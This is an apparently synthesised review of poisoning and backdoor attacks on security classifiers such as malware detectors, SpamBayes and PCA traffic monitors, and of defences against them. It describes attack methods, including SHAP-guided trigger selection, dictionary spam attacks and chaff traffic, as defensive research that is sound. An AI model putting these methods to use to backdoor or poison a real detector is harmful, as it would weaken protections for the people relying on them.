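# Defending security classifiers against poisoned training data and backdoors

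## How security classifiers are poisoned, and how a defence is tested

A security classifier is a machine learning model that labels an input as malicious or benign. Malware detectors do this for files, spam filters for messages and intrusion detectors for network traffic. Each learns the difference from past examples, most of which come from outsiders, including the people who write malware and send spam. Poisoning means tampering with training data or labels to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest poisoning attacks to computer security, citing one in 2006 against software that wrote signatures for computer worms and another in 2008 against a spam filter. A defender can choose a model that tampering does not easily sway, or add steps to find and remove the damage, but it is hard to tell whether either defence has worked.

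### Where the training data comes from

Malware detectors commonly examine a file without running it. Software first converts the file into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its size, header entries, strings and any digital signature. A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of feature values that separate malicious files from benign ones. One popular algorithm, LightGBM, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

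Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe in *EMBER2024* how they built a large public training set of this kind. Every day from September 2023 to December 2024, they identified files that had just appeared for the first time on VirusTotal, a service that scans files uploaded by anyone with about 70 antivirus products. They looked the same files up again at least 90 days later, to allow time for the products to be updated. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the files in between. This rule labelled 3.2 million files without requiring an analyst to open any of them.

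Commercial vendors work at a larger scale and need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). The paper adds that harmless software is the hard part to cover, because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of different compilers. Vendors therefore buy labelled files from platforms that accept uploads from the public, and add a smaller set that their own staff have vetted. They have to keep buying files because malware changes and detectors become outdated. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) notes that each round of retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the data.

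A classic spam filter learns from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. It counts words to find which are typical of each group, then scores new messages accordingly. Strangers write the messages it learns from, and in many systems the recipients label them by pressing a button.

Intrusion detectors learn from records of connections. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical design for spotting infected machines. A monitoring tool reduces the captured packets to a log with one line per connection, giving the addresses, ports, protocol, duration, and the packets and bytes sent each way. The software then divides the log into short windows, such as 30 seconds, and computes statistics for each internal machine and destination port. These are the number of connections of each type,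 the number of distinct outside addresses, and the smallest, largest and total volume, which together give roughly 1,100 features. Anyone who can make a machine on the network send or receive traffic can add lines to that log.

### Who can tamper, and to what end

The four attackers who matter most here differ in what they control: submitted examples, labels, the finished model, or the training set from inside.

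The submitter can only contribute examples, by uploading a file to a public platform, sending mail or opening connections. Where a pool of antivirus engines assigns the labels, the submitter cannot get malware into the data labelled as benign. Severi and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the only practical route in this setting is the clean-label attack, in which the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels. The submitter builds working, harmless programs that carry a chosen pattern, and the engines correctly label them benign.

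An attacker who controls labels does not need to be this careful. Someone with enough accounts can report their own spam as legitimate, and someone inside a labelling contractor can mark a malicious file as clean. Each false label directly teaches the model the wrong answer, but a second opinion on the same example can expose it, unlike a harmless program used as poison, whose label is correct.

An attacker can also supply the finished model. Severi and colleagues (2020) doubted that this threat applies to security companies, which tend to train in-house or rent only the hardware. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) considers a different defender, such as a bank or hospital that buys a detector or downloads one from a public repository, so both views can be right. These defenders usually have no training data to inspect, and they face a stronger attacker. In experiments on image classifiers,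 *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found that hidden behaviour was harder to detect and remove when the attacker could edit the model's parameters than when the attacker could only poison data.

The last type of attacker is the insider, an employee or intruder with access to the training set. The insider can add, alter, relabel or delete examples, including vetted ones, even after any filter has run. Defences that rely on a small trusted sample are vulnerable because the insider may be able to reach that sample too.

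Some attackers want the model to fail in general. If poisoned data makes a spam filter block enough legitimate mail, its owner will switch it off. Ordinary testing can detect this kind of poisoning because performance drops for everyone.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes a model err as the attacker wishes when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model works normally. For a detector that works on features, Utomo and colleagues write the trigger as a list of features and the values to give them, T = {(f₁, v₁), …, (f_k, v_k)}. Applying the trigger to a file means overwriting those features with those values. If F is the model trained on untampered data and F_b is the backdoored one, the attacker wants F_b(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x, and F_b(x_T) = benign for every malicious file x_T that carries the trigger.

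In the clean-label version, the attacker places the trigger in a small share of the benign training files. The poisoning rate is the number of these poisoned files as a percentage of the whole training set, and 1% is common in experiments. The trigger's combination of values then appears in many benign files and few or no malicious ones. Training therefore shifts the model's boundary so that the combination counts as evidence that a file is harmless. Later, the attacker puts the same values into real malware. Severi and colleagues showed in 2020 that this works against Windows malware detectors.

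In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious file at test time until an untampered model misjudges it, which requires no access to training. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test inputs. A backdoor is easy to confuse with evasion because in both cases the detector passes a malicious file that the attacker has modified.

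### Built-in and add-on defences

A built-in defence comes from a choice made before training: the type of model, the features, the rule for fitting the model to the data, or the structure of an ensemble (a group of models that vote). An add-on defence is a separate step attached to a pipeline or a finished model. It may filter suspicious examples out of the training data, scan a model for signs of a backdoor, repair the model, or check inputs as they arrive. An owner can attach an add-on to a detector already in service and remove it if it causes trouble. Changing a built-in defence generally means training a new model.

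The border between filtering the data and changing how the model is trained is not always clear. A rule that ignores the examples the model fits worst is part of the training procedure, but it does exactly what a filter does. The 2024 defence by Severi and colleagues is a filter, but it works by repeatedly training a model, starting with the data it trusts most and using the model's errors to decide which group of examples to admit next. Controls on the data supply are also hard to classify. A cap on how many examples any one source may contribute is a design decision made in advance, but it acts on the data, not the model.

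One usable rule is that a step is an add-on if, without it, the same model would train in the same way on different data. By this rule, filters and source caps are add-ons and altered training rules are not, though some cases will remain a matter of judgement.

### What to measure

Researchers often report three measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered malicious inputs that the model passes as benign. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the model flags as malicious.

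Clean accuracy is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. Utomo and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data of a Windows malware detector, keeping the same trigger features but varying the values they assigned to them and the benign files they poisoned. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.0% in every setting, while the average attack success rate ranged from 6% to 99%.

#### Comparing with an untampered model

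The attack success rate can overstate the effect of poisoning, because some files with the trigger would also get past a clean detector. If a poisoned detector passes 980 of 1,000 malicious files that carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 98%. But a detector of the same type, trained on data that nobody tampered with, might pass 300 of the same files because the trigger happens to make malware look harmless. For those 300 files the attack is evasion, and poisoning explains at most the remaining 680.

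In this case, a filter that removed every poisoned example would bring the rate down to about 30%, and a reader who expected zero would wrongly count that as a partial failure. A repair that brought the rate down to 5% would have undone the poisoning and also made the model better at resisting some evasion, and perhaps more likely to flag inputs of every kind.

A trigger can fool a detector that was never poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues found that an untampered detector let through up to 90% of triggered files in one published attack and none in another. In a 2024 study, Severi and colleagues found that one type of trigger fooled a neural network for botnet detection even without poisoning, and they placed that case outside the scope of their defence.

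Some researchers build the comparison into the metric. Utomo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the untampered model detects the triggered file and the backdoored model passes it. A rule that excludes only malware the untampered model misses before the trigger is added would remove the detector's ordinary mistakes. It would still count files that evade the untampered model because of the trigger itself. The safe practice is to run the triggered files through both models and report both results.

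#### Why two points of false positives can be too many

Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks require a false positive rate below 0.1%. If a scanner sees a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones a day, and catches 950 of the malicious ones, a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day, about one for each real alarm. A defence that raised the rate by two percentage points, to 2.1%, would increase the false alarms to 21,000, and only about one alarm in 23 would be real. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, the extra 20,000 would take about 1,700 hours a day, the full working day of more than 200 people.

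Even if all 1,000 malicious files carried a trigger and the undefended scanner missed every one, the defence could restore at most 950 detections a day. It would also wrongly flag 20,000 programs, many of which customers need for their work.

Accuracy on clean data understates the harm a defence does by raising false positives. The standard test set that Utomo and colleagues used holds 100,000 benign and 100,000 malicious files. If the false positive rate rises by two percentage points, the classifier makes 2,000 more errors among the 200,000 files, so accuracy falls by only one point, say from 98% to 97%. Concluding from that small drop that the defence does little harm is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists among its pitfalls. The fallacy is to interpret a performance figure without considering how rare the malicious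 class is.

A single score that combines clean accuracy and attack success has the same weakness. Lukas and Kerschbaum define a defence's effectiveness as clean accuracy minus attack success rate, averaged over runs, so a point of accuracy counts as much as a point of attack success. They add that the right balance depends on the use and that one should look at the whole range of trade-offs. For a busy scanner, the balance strongly favours few false positives, so a useful report on a security classifier gives the defence's results at a fixed false positive rate.

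### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most defences look for a particular sign of poisoning, such as examples that cluster together or sit far from the rest of the data. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, for example by trying not to leave that sign. NIST treats this as part of the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

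To test a defence soundly, the tester should assume that the attacker knows the features, the filter, its thresholds and the training procedure, but should not give the attacker any more access because of that knowledge. Someone who can only submit samples, for example, still has the same poisoning rate and no control over labels after reading the defence's source code. The tester then has to build a new attack aimed at whatever the defence relies on. Running an old attack with more poison, or choosing from attacks that predate the defence, is not enough.

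*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tests a defence for image recognition that separates poisoned images from clean ones by two signals: how uncertain the suspect model is about an image, and how poorly the image fits its label according to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text. The main experiments assumed an attacker who did not know about the defence. Further experiments gave the attacker complete knowledge of it, but no control over training beyond injecting images. They tested two attacks, each with 5% of the data poisoned. One changed its trigger to make the suspect model less certain, and the other mixed image features to improve the fit measured by CLIP. Under the first attack, many poisoned images escaped the detection region, but most of those had only a faint trigger, and images with a strong trigger mostly stayed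 inside. Each attack targeted only one signal, whereas a determined attacker would try to beat both at once.

That result suggests that testers must always measure how much attack success is lost by hiding the trigger, because a trigger that blends in is often weaker. In malware experiments by Utomo and colleagues, an attack using rare values in the trigger reached 98% success on their older data set, and a standard outlier filter found every poisoned file. With values from the high end of the normal range, the attack still reached 94%, and the filter found 6% of the poisoned files. Hiding the trigger therefore lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. These success rates come from models trained on unfiltered data, so they don't show how well either attack would work after filtering. The researchers also changed only feature values, without building working programs, and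 did not tune the second trigger against the filter. Even so, a defender who tested only the first trigger would have greatly overestimated the filter.

Surviving an adaptive test is still limited evidence that a defence works. It shows that the testers, who are often the defence's own designers, did not find a successful attack in the time they had. NIST says that most mitigations in this field are empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and may fail against the next attack. Some models can be proved to withstand every attack up to a stated size, but this guarantee reduces accuracy.

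### How well researchers test backdoor defences

The largest survey of testing practice is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Abad, Krček and colleagues, which dates from November 2025. It covers 183 papers that proposed backdoor defences between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Abad and colleagues also compared about 15 defences against five attacks, on three image collections and four types of neural network. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 finished and entered the main results, using over 170 days of computing.

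Abad and colleagues report that 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Their conclusion says "only" these sets were used, but their introduction leaves room for others alongside them, which is the safer reading. Even on that reading, the field relies heavily on easy data. ImageNet-1K, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appears in about a fifth of the papers.

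About 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This count deserves more trust than the remark in Abad and colleagues' introduction that such tests almost never happen. However, a paper counts if it considers an adaptive attacker at all, which they say is not enough to show that a defence is effective. Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy (48% at AI venues and 39% at security venues), so readers often can't tell how much a defence reduced it.

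The experiments support the concern about easy data. Several defences did well on the digits, but on ImageNet only one kept the model accurate (roughly 66% to 80%) while holding the attack success rate at 1% or less. The others left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half the defences. Many defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. The team ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledges that some would probably do better with tuning.

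All of this concerns images. How much of it holds for malware, spam and network traffic?

The findings about method carry over well. Running an experiment only once, not reporting clean accuracy, or testing only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence weakens a malware study as much as an image study. Security research also has these kinds of problems. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats a list of ten recurring pitfalls in security machine learning, including inappropriate threat models and lab-only evaluation.

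Defence rankings and success rates measured on images may not carry over to security classifiers, for reasons Severi and colleagues set out in their 2024 study. Many image defences examine the inner layers of a neural network, but many security classifiers are decision trees, which have no such layers. Some defences search for one class that is suspiciously easy to reach from all the others, which is less useful when the only classes are malicious and benign. Repair methods usually need examples known to be clean, and confirming that a program is clean takes an expert, while anyone can check a photograph of a dog. Security classifiers must also keep false positives within tight limits.

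Selective Amnesia, a defence from image classification, trains a network on random labels until it forgets everything, then retrains it on clean data, aiming to restore its normal skill without the backdoor. On a botnet detector, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not stop the attack entirely.

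Some of the differences between images and security data help the defender. An attacker must submit files that run or traffic that obeys the protocol, so they cannot put a trigger just anywhere. Effective triggers tend to use the features that matter most to the classifier, and the poison sits among the examples labelled benign. A defender can use both facts to narrow the search, but an image defence uses neither. Clean-label attacks, which Abad and colleagues found image research largely overlooks, are the normal case for a malware feed. An image defence with a strong record against mislabelled pictures therefore still has to be tested on security data to show whether it works there.

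## Early spam filters and network monitors: rejecting bad examples or training robustly

Security researchers tried both add-on and built-in defences against poisoning about ten years before the image defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed. In 2008, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, poisoned a spam filter, then protected it by discarding harmful training messages. A year later, several of the same people poisoned a network monitor and protected it by changing the training rule so that extreme data had little influence on the model.

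### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter of the word-counting kind. It had more than 700,000 downloads when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked it. Each word w gets a raw score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. If the training set is half spam, P(w) is just the proportion of spam among the messages containing w. A word seen only once would get an extreme score on thin evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the score towards a starting guess x:

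f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages with the word, and s sets how much weight the guess carries.

To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical evidence, to get H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w)), where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per word. H is close to 1 when the words look like spam. S uses the same formula with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), and is close to 1 when the words look legitimate. The message score, I = (1 + H − S)/2, runs from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes passes a message that scores up to 0.15, calls it spam above 0.9, and marks anything in between as unsure.

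### What a hundred poisoned messages do

Nelson and colleagues assumed a weak attacker, who can send mail that the victim later trains on but cannot choose its headers. Every attack message is correctly labeled as spam in the training set, so this is a clean-label attack, although the attacker's goal is to block legitimate mail rather than let spam through.

The attacker fills the messages with ordinary words. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The word "meeting", which appeared in 500 legitimate messages and 10 spam, rises from a score of 0.02 to 0.18 and still counts as a sign of legitimate mail. A colleague's surname, which appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, jumps from nearly 0 to 0.83. A message containing just these two words goes from a score of about 0.001 to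 0.51, which the filter labels unsure. A message containing "meeting" and five such rare words would score about 0.92 and go to the spam folder. The scores of rare words rise so much because few legitimate messages contain them to offset the attacker's messages.

Under this scoring rule, a word's score doesn't depend on any other word, and raising it never lowers the score of a message that contains the word. The best strategy for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim is therefore to include every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, which also covers slang and misspellings. On a 10,000-message training set drawn from a public corpus based on Enron's email, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages were 1%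 of the total. When attack messages were 2% of the total, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail together, so a limit on message length would have made the attack much harder.

The same paper describes a focused attack, which blocks one specific message. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid might send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. This attack needs far fewer words and leaves other mail almost unaffected.

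### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues' main proposed defence, reject on negative impact, trains the filter with and without each candidate message and discards the message if training on it clearly increases the filter's mistakes.

In a toy example of the procedure, the training set has two legitimate messages, "meeting budget" and "meeting lunch", and two spam messages, "prize click" and "prize loan". To keep the arithmetic short, the filter uses the raw score P(w), gives unseen words 0.5, and labels a message spam if its words' scores average more than 0.5. The defender has a validation set of three legitimate messages and two spam messages, used only to count mistakes. With no candidate added, the filter classifies all five correctly. The table gives the scores of the three legitimate messages after each candidate is added to the training set as spam.

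| Candidate | "budget friday report" | "lunch meeting friday" | "budget lunch report" | Legitimate messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Every word in the dictionary | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 3 |
| "prize friday report" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "acme tender bid" | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The ordinary spam in the third row does some harm because it happens to mention Friday and a report. A rule that rejects any candidate causing two or more validation messages to be misclassified would keep it and discard the dictionary message. The rule would also keep "acme tender bid", a focused attack, because no validation message contains those words. That attack raises the score of the real bid, "meeting acme tender bid", from 0.38 to 0.75, so the filter blocks it.

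The actual experiment used the same design with more mail. For each candidate, Nelson and colleagues drew a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, five times over, and averaged the change in mistakes. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those figures caught every dictionary message with no false alarms. It did not catch the focused attack, for the reason the toy example shows.

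The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is fairly narrow, considering that only about half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate. An innocent message can do that much harm because the filter has only 20 others to learn from, but with a much larger training set, even an attack message would have little measurable effect. The test also assumes that the defender draws the training sets from clean mail. If 1% of the pool were already dictionary messages, nearly one in five of the 20-message training sets would contain one, and adding another to those sets would do much less visible damage.

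The method requires five extra rounds of training per candidate, which limits where it can be used. That is trivial for a filter that counts words, but a malware detector built from thousands of decision trees, with millions of candidate files, would need millions of extra training runs, even if each one used a small sample.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence in the paper leaves the poisoned messages in and adjusts the cutoffs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam alike, so a legitimate message may still rank below most spam even when its score is above the old limit. The defender trains on half of the mail, scores the other half, and computes for each possible cutoff t:

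g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

The lower cutoff goes where g is 0.05 or 0.10, and the upper one where g is 0.95 or 0.90. With these cutoffs the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam at any attack strength the group tried, though it marked a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages. Users would have had to sort through the spam themselves, so the thresholds protected legitimate mail but removed most of the filter's usefulness.

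### ANTIDOTE and the effect of one extreme point

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that learns without labelled examples. The detector monitors the volume of traffic on the links of a large network, learns what is normal, and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it, as when someone floods a target in a denial-of-service attack. The data came from Abilene, a research backbone network in the United States.

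The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day, so a few directions account for most of the variation. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal. For a new set of link measurements y, it subtracts the average ȳ and removes the normal part, which leaves a residual r = (I − PPᵀ)(y − ȳ), where the columns of P are the normal directions. It raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold.

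An attacker who plans to flood a target along a certain path can first send chaff, or useless extra traffic, along that path for some weeks. The chaff increases the variance in that direction. Principal component analysis fits the normal part to the directions of greatest variance, so the normal part tilts towards the path. Much of the later flood then falls within the normal part, and the residual stays small.

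In the group's early experiments, published in 2008, adding an average of 10% extra traffic to the poisoned link made the detector miss 24% of attacks, six times the share it missed without poisoning. An attacker who increased the volume by 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Including more directions in the detector's model of normal traffic did not help. Rubinstein and colleagues later found that moderate amounts of this added traffic, known as chaff, pushed the detector towards random guessing.

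A single extreme point can turn the main direction found by ordinary principal component analysis, because variance squares each distance from the average. For example, nine measurements of two links might run from −4 to 4 in steps of one on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis they are all 0, except that the points at ±3 have the value 1 and the points at ±2 have −1. The variance is 60/9, or about 6.7, horizontally and 4/9, or about 0.4, vertically, so the main direction is horizontal. Adding a tenth point at (0, 20) lowers the horizontal variance to 6.0 and raises the vertical variance to 36.4, which turns the main direction by 90 degrees.

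ANTIDOTE replaces variance with a measure of spread that large values affect very little, the median absolute deviation. For a direction v it is

MAD(v) = median of |v·xᵢ − m|, where m is the median of all the v·xᵢ.

In the example, the extra point leaves the horizontal value at 2 and raises the vertical value only from 0 to 0.5. Without the point, this measure is greatest in directions about 27 degrees either side of the horizontal. Adding the point reduces that angle to about 22 degrees, a turn of only about 5 degrees. Moving the point from 20 to 2,000 would make no further difference, because a median depends on the order of the values, not on the size of the largest. ANTIDOTE searches for the directions with the greatest spread by this measure. It also sets the alarm threshold with medians, because an ordinary threshold estimated from residuals that include chaff would be too high.

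Rubinstein and colleagues found that chaff distorted the robust model far less than the ordinary one, and that the robust detector kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. But they had designed the chaff to increase variance, which ordinary principal component analysis maximises. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would have to target the median instead, for example by sending moderate chaff in more than half of the measuring intervals. Someone with one compromised machine and a few weeks could do this.

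A robust measure does not fix the detector's other problems. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already studied a week of traffic from two backbone networks, Abilene and Geant, and found this type of detector hard to tune. They also found that a large anomaly could contaminate the normal part even when no attacker was trying to do so, which is a reason to train robustly even where poisoning seems unlikely.

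### Poisoned points placed close together

Reject on negative impact tests one candidate at a time, so an attacker can exploit messages whose combined harm it never measures. In the earlier toy spam filter, the attacker could split the dictionary attack into two messages, "budget lunch" and "friday report". Training on "budget lunch" alone makes the filter misclassify no legitimate messages, and training on "friday report" alone makes it misclassify one, so a rule that rejects at two would accept both. Training on both makes it misclassify two.

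Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that common filters for cleaning training data have a similar weakness. They considered five filters, each of which scores every training point by how unusual it looks and discards the highest-scoring points before training.

| Filter | What makes a point suspicious | Why a tight cluster gets through |
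|---|---|---|
| L2 | It lies far from the centre of its class | The cluster needs only a moderate distance, and it drags the centre towards itself |
| Slab | It lies far from its class centre, measured along the line between the two class centres | The cluster moves the line as well as the centre |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data fits it badly | That model has also trained on the cluster |
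| SVD | It sticks out of the few directions that account for most of the data | Enough points in one direction make it one of those directions |
| k-NN | Its nearest neighbours are far away | Its nearest neighbours are the other poisoned points |

If an attacker adds 120 identical poisoned messages to 4,000 clean ones (3%), each has 119 neighbours at distance zero, so they look the least suspicious under a nearest-neighbour test. If they all belong to a class with 2,000 clean messages, they also shift the class centre about 6% of the way towards themselves, which makes each poisoned message look slightly more normal and some clean ones slightly less so. In training, all 120 push the boundary the same way, like a single message with 120 times the weight.

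Choosing the best location for poisoned points is a hard optimisation problem. The attacker wants to maximise the finished model's error, but the model depends on the poisoned points, so testing each position requires training a new model. The points must also lie in the region that the filters accept. Koh and colleagues used three approximations. The first uses influence functions to estimate how moving a poisoned point slightly would change the test error, then moves it in the harmful direction. The second, the KKT attack, picks a bad model in advance and solves for poisoned points that would make training produce it. The third, the min-max attack, uses training error in place of test error, which lets it alternate between finding the most damaging allowed point and updating the model.

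On the Enron spam data, with 3% poisoned points, the influence attack raised the classifier's test error from 2.9% to 18.3%, the KKT attack to 22.5%, and the min-max attack to 23.7%. On film reviews, 3% poisoned points raised the error from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters failed against them.

The loss filter still helped in some of the experiments. This makes sense for a linear classifier that ignores examples it already fits comfortably. A poisoned point can influence such a model only if the model fits it at least a little badly, and the loss filter measures how badly the model fits each point. The attacker therefore has to find points with enough loss to affect the model but too little for the filter to remove them.

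These attacks were fully adaptive, and the attackers also knew the clean training data and chose both the content and the label of each poisoned message. A spammer whose mail always enters training as spam could not choose the label, and an owner with a trusted test set would notice an error rate of 24%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the filters, but weaker evidence about what an outsider could do to a given spam filter.

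### What became of both ideas

SpamBayes users quickly took an interest in reject on negative impact. In April 2008, Justin Mason suggested on the project's mailing list that it might be worth implementing against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that they probably already did something similar by intuition, the few times they trained a filter by hand.

The idea suits attacks in which each poisoned example does visible harm. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues objected to defences that assume this in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (2019), because an attacker on a security system may add just a few examples to hide one specific activity, as in the focused attack. Backdoors are even harder to catch this way, because a validation set with no triggered files would show no drop in performance. Filters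 against backdoors in malware data therefore look for other signs.

Reject on negative impact is still in use. *Detection and Mitigation of Data Poisoning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Špác, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology, combines it with the L2 distance filter, aiming for the accuracy of reject on negative impact at closer to the speed of the filter. Špác tested the combination on two sets of Android apps, Drebin-215 and LAMDA, using a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The attacks were random label flips, label flips on the apps furthest from the classifier's boundary, and a backdoor. The thesis reports faster cleaning and high resilience to the furthest-first flips, even at higher poisoning rates. The method would be expected to stop those flips, because a wrong label on a clear-cut app does obvious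 damage. The abstract does not report similar resilience to the backdoor.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) put robust training to a harder test. It studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, from several inputs, and tested three main defences. TRIM repeatedly picks the subset of the data that the model fits best and trains only on that subset. Huber regression counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, so that no single point can dominate, much as ANTIDOTE limits an extreme measurement. SEVER removes points that have an unusual effect on the model during training.

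The attack chooses poisoned points to maximise α · (damage to the model) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection), where α is the weight the attacker gives to damage. The risk term is lowest for points about one standard error above or below the line that fits the clean data, because many clean points are at least that far from the line. Each of these poisoned points does less harm than an extreme point would, so the attacker adds more of them.

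Against the stealthiest version (α = 0.1), most of the defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. Huber regression did poorly on three of the four data sets. Even against the undisguised attack (α = 1), some defences helped only while less than roughly 15% of the points were poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poison moves the model so far that clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones, so a rule that trusts the best-fitting points throws out the clean data. In a made-up example, TRIM began to miss poison once about 24% of the points were poisoned, even though they told it exactly how many poisoned points there were.

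They did not design the attack to beat any particular defence, and it still got past the defences, which makes the result more worrying. But they tested it on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, at poisoning rates far higher than the 1% common in malware experiments. They justify the high rates by pointing to networks of identical sensors, where one flaw lets an attacker take over many devices at once. That reasoning could also apply to network monitoring, but it is a poor fit for a malware feed with many unrelated contributors.

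Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and rejects points outside a set range around each prediction. Poisoned data increases the estimated uncertainty, which widens the range, so the defence does not start rejecting clean points as the amount of poison grows. BayesClean does not need an estimate of the poisoning rate, and it beat most of the other defences once that rate passed 20% to 30%. DUTI, a rival method that checks against a small trusted set, also did well on every data set except the house prices. Neither method was tested against an attacker who knew which defence was in use, and BayesClean's range would be an obvious target for such an attacker.

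## Whether the choice of model protects a Windows malware detector

Some researchers have reported that certain types of malware detection model resist backdoors without any added protection, but others have planted backdoors in the same types with near-total success. These results differ mostly because the researchers gave the attacker different amounts of power.

### EMBER and the models trained on it

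Much of this work uses EMBER, a public collection of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. The version that Severi and colleagues attacked in 2020 has 2,351 features per file. It provides 600,000 labelled files for training and 200,000 for testing, and half of each set is malicious. A file counts as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it. This rule keeps doubtful files out of the malicious class, so the classes are probably easier to separate than in a vendor's live feed.

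Most EMBER features come from hashing. For example, the software assigns each text string in a program to one of a fixed number of buckets and stores the counts. An attacker cannot easily find strings that would produce a desired set of counts. Only 35 features are plain values that an attacker can edit directly, such as the file's size, its timestamp or the number of web addresses in it.

EMBER's creators also released a LightGBM detector with 100 trees. Severi and colleagues attacked this type of model and their own four-layer neural network, EmberNN. Before any poisoning, the LightGBM model missed 1.7% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign files, while EmberNN missed 1.1% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

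### How the attacker chooses a trigger

The attack relies on SHAP, a method for explaining predictions that splits a model's score for a file into a contribution from each feature. Positive contributions push the score towards malicious and negative ones towards benign. The attacker adds up the absolute values of each feature's contributions over the training files and builds the trigger from the features with the largest totals, which are the ones that most influence the verdict.

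The attacker then needs a value for each feature. One strategy takes the value that occurs least often in the data, because few other files there pull against the poisoned ones. Another takes the value v that minimises

1/c_v + Σ|S_v|

where c_v is the number of files with that value and Σ|S_v| is the total size of its SHAP contributions. A value scores low if it is not too rare and the model draws almost no conclusion from it, which leaves the poisoned files free to decide what it means.

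Both strategies choose each value separately, and after three or four features no real file matches the combination. A third, combined strategy avoids this. It starts with the feature that leans most towards benign, picks a common value that also leans that way, discards every file without that value, and repeats the search on the rest. If 400 of 1,000 files share a timestamp and 150 of those have five sections, the second step searches only the 400 and the third only the 150. The finished trigger, even with 32 features, may already match hundreds or thousands of real files.

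### Success against trees and a neural network

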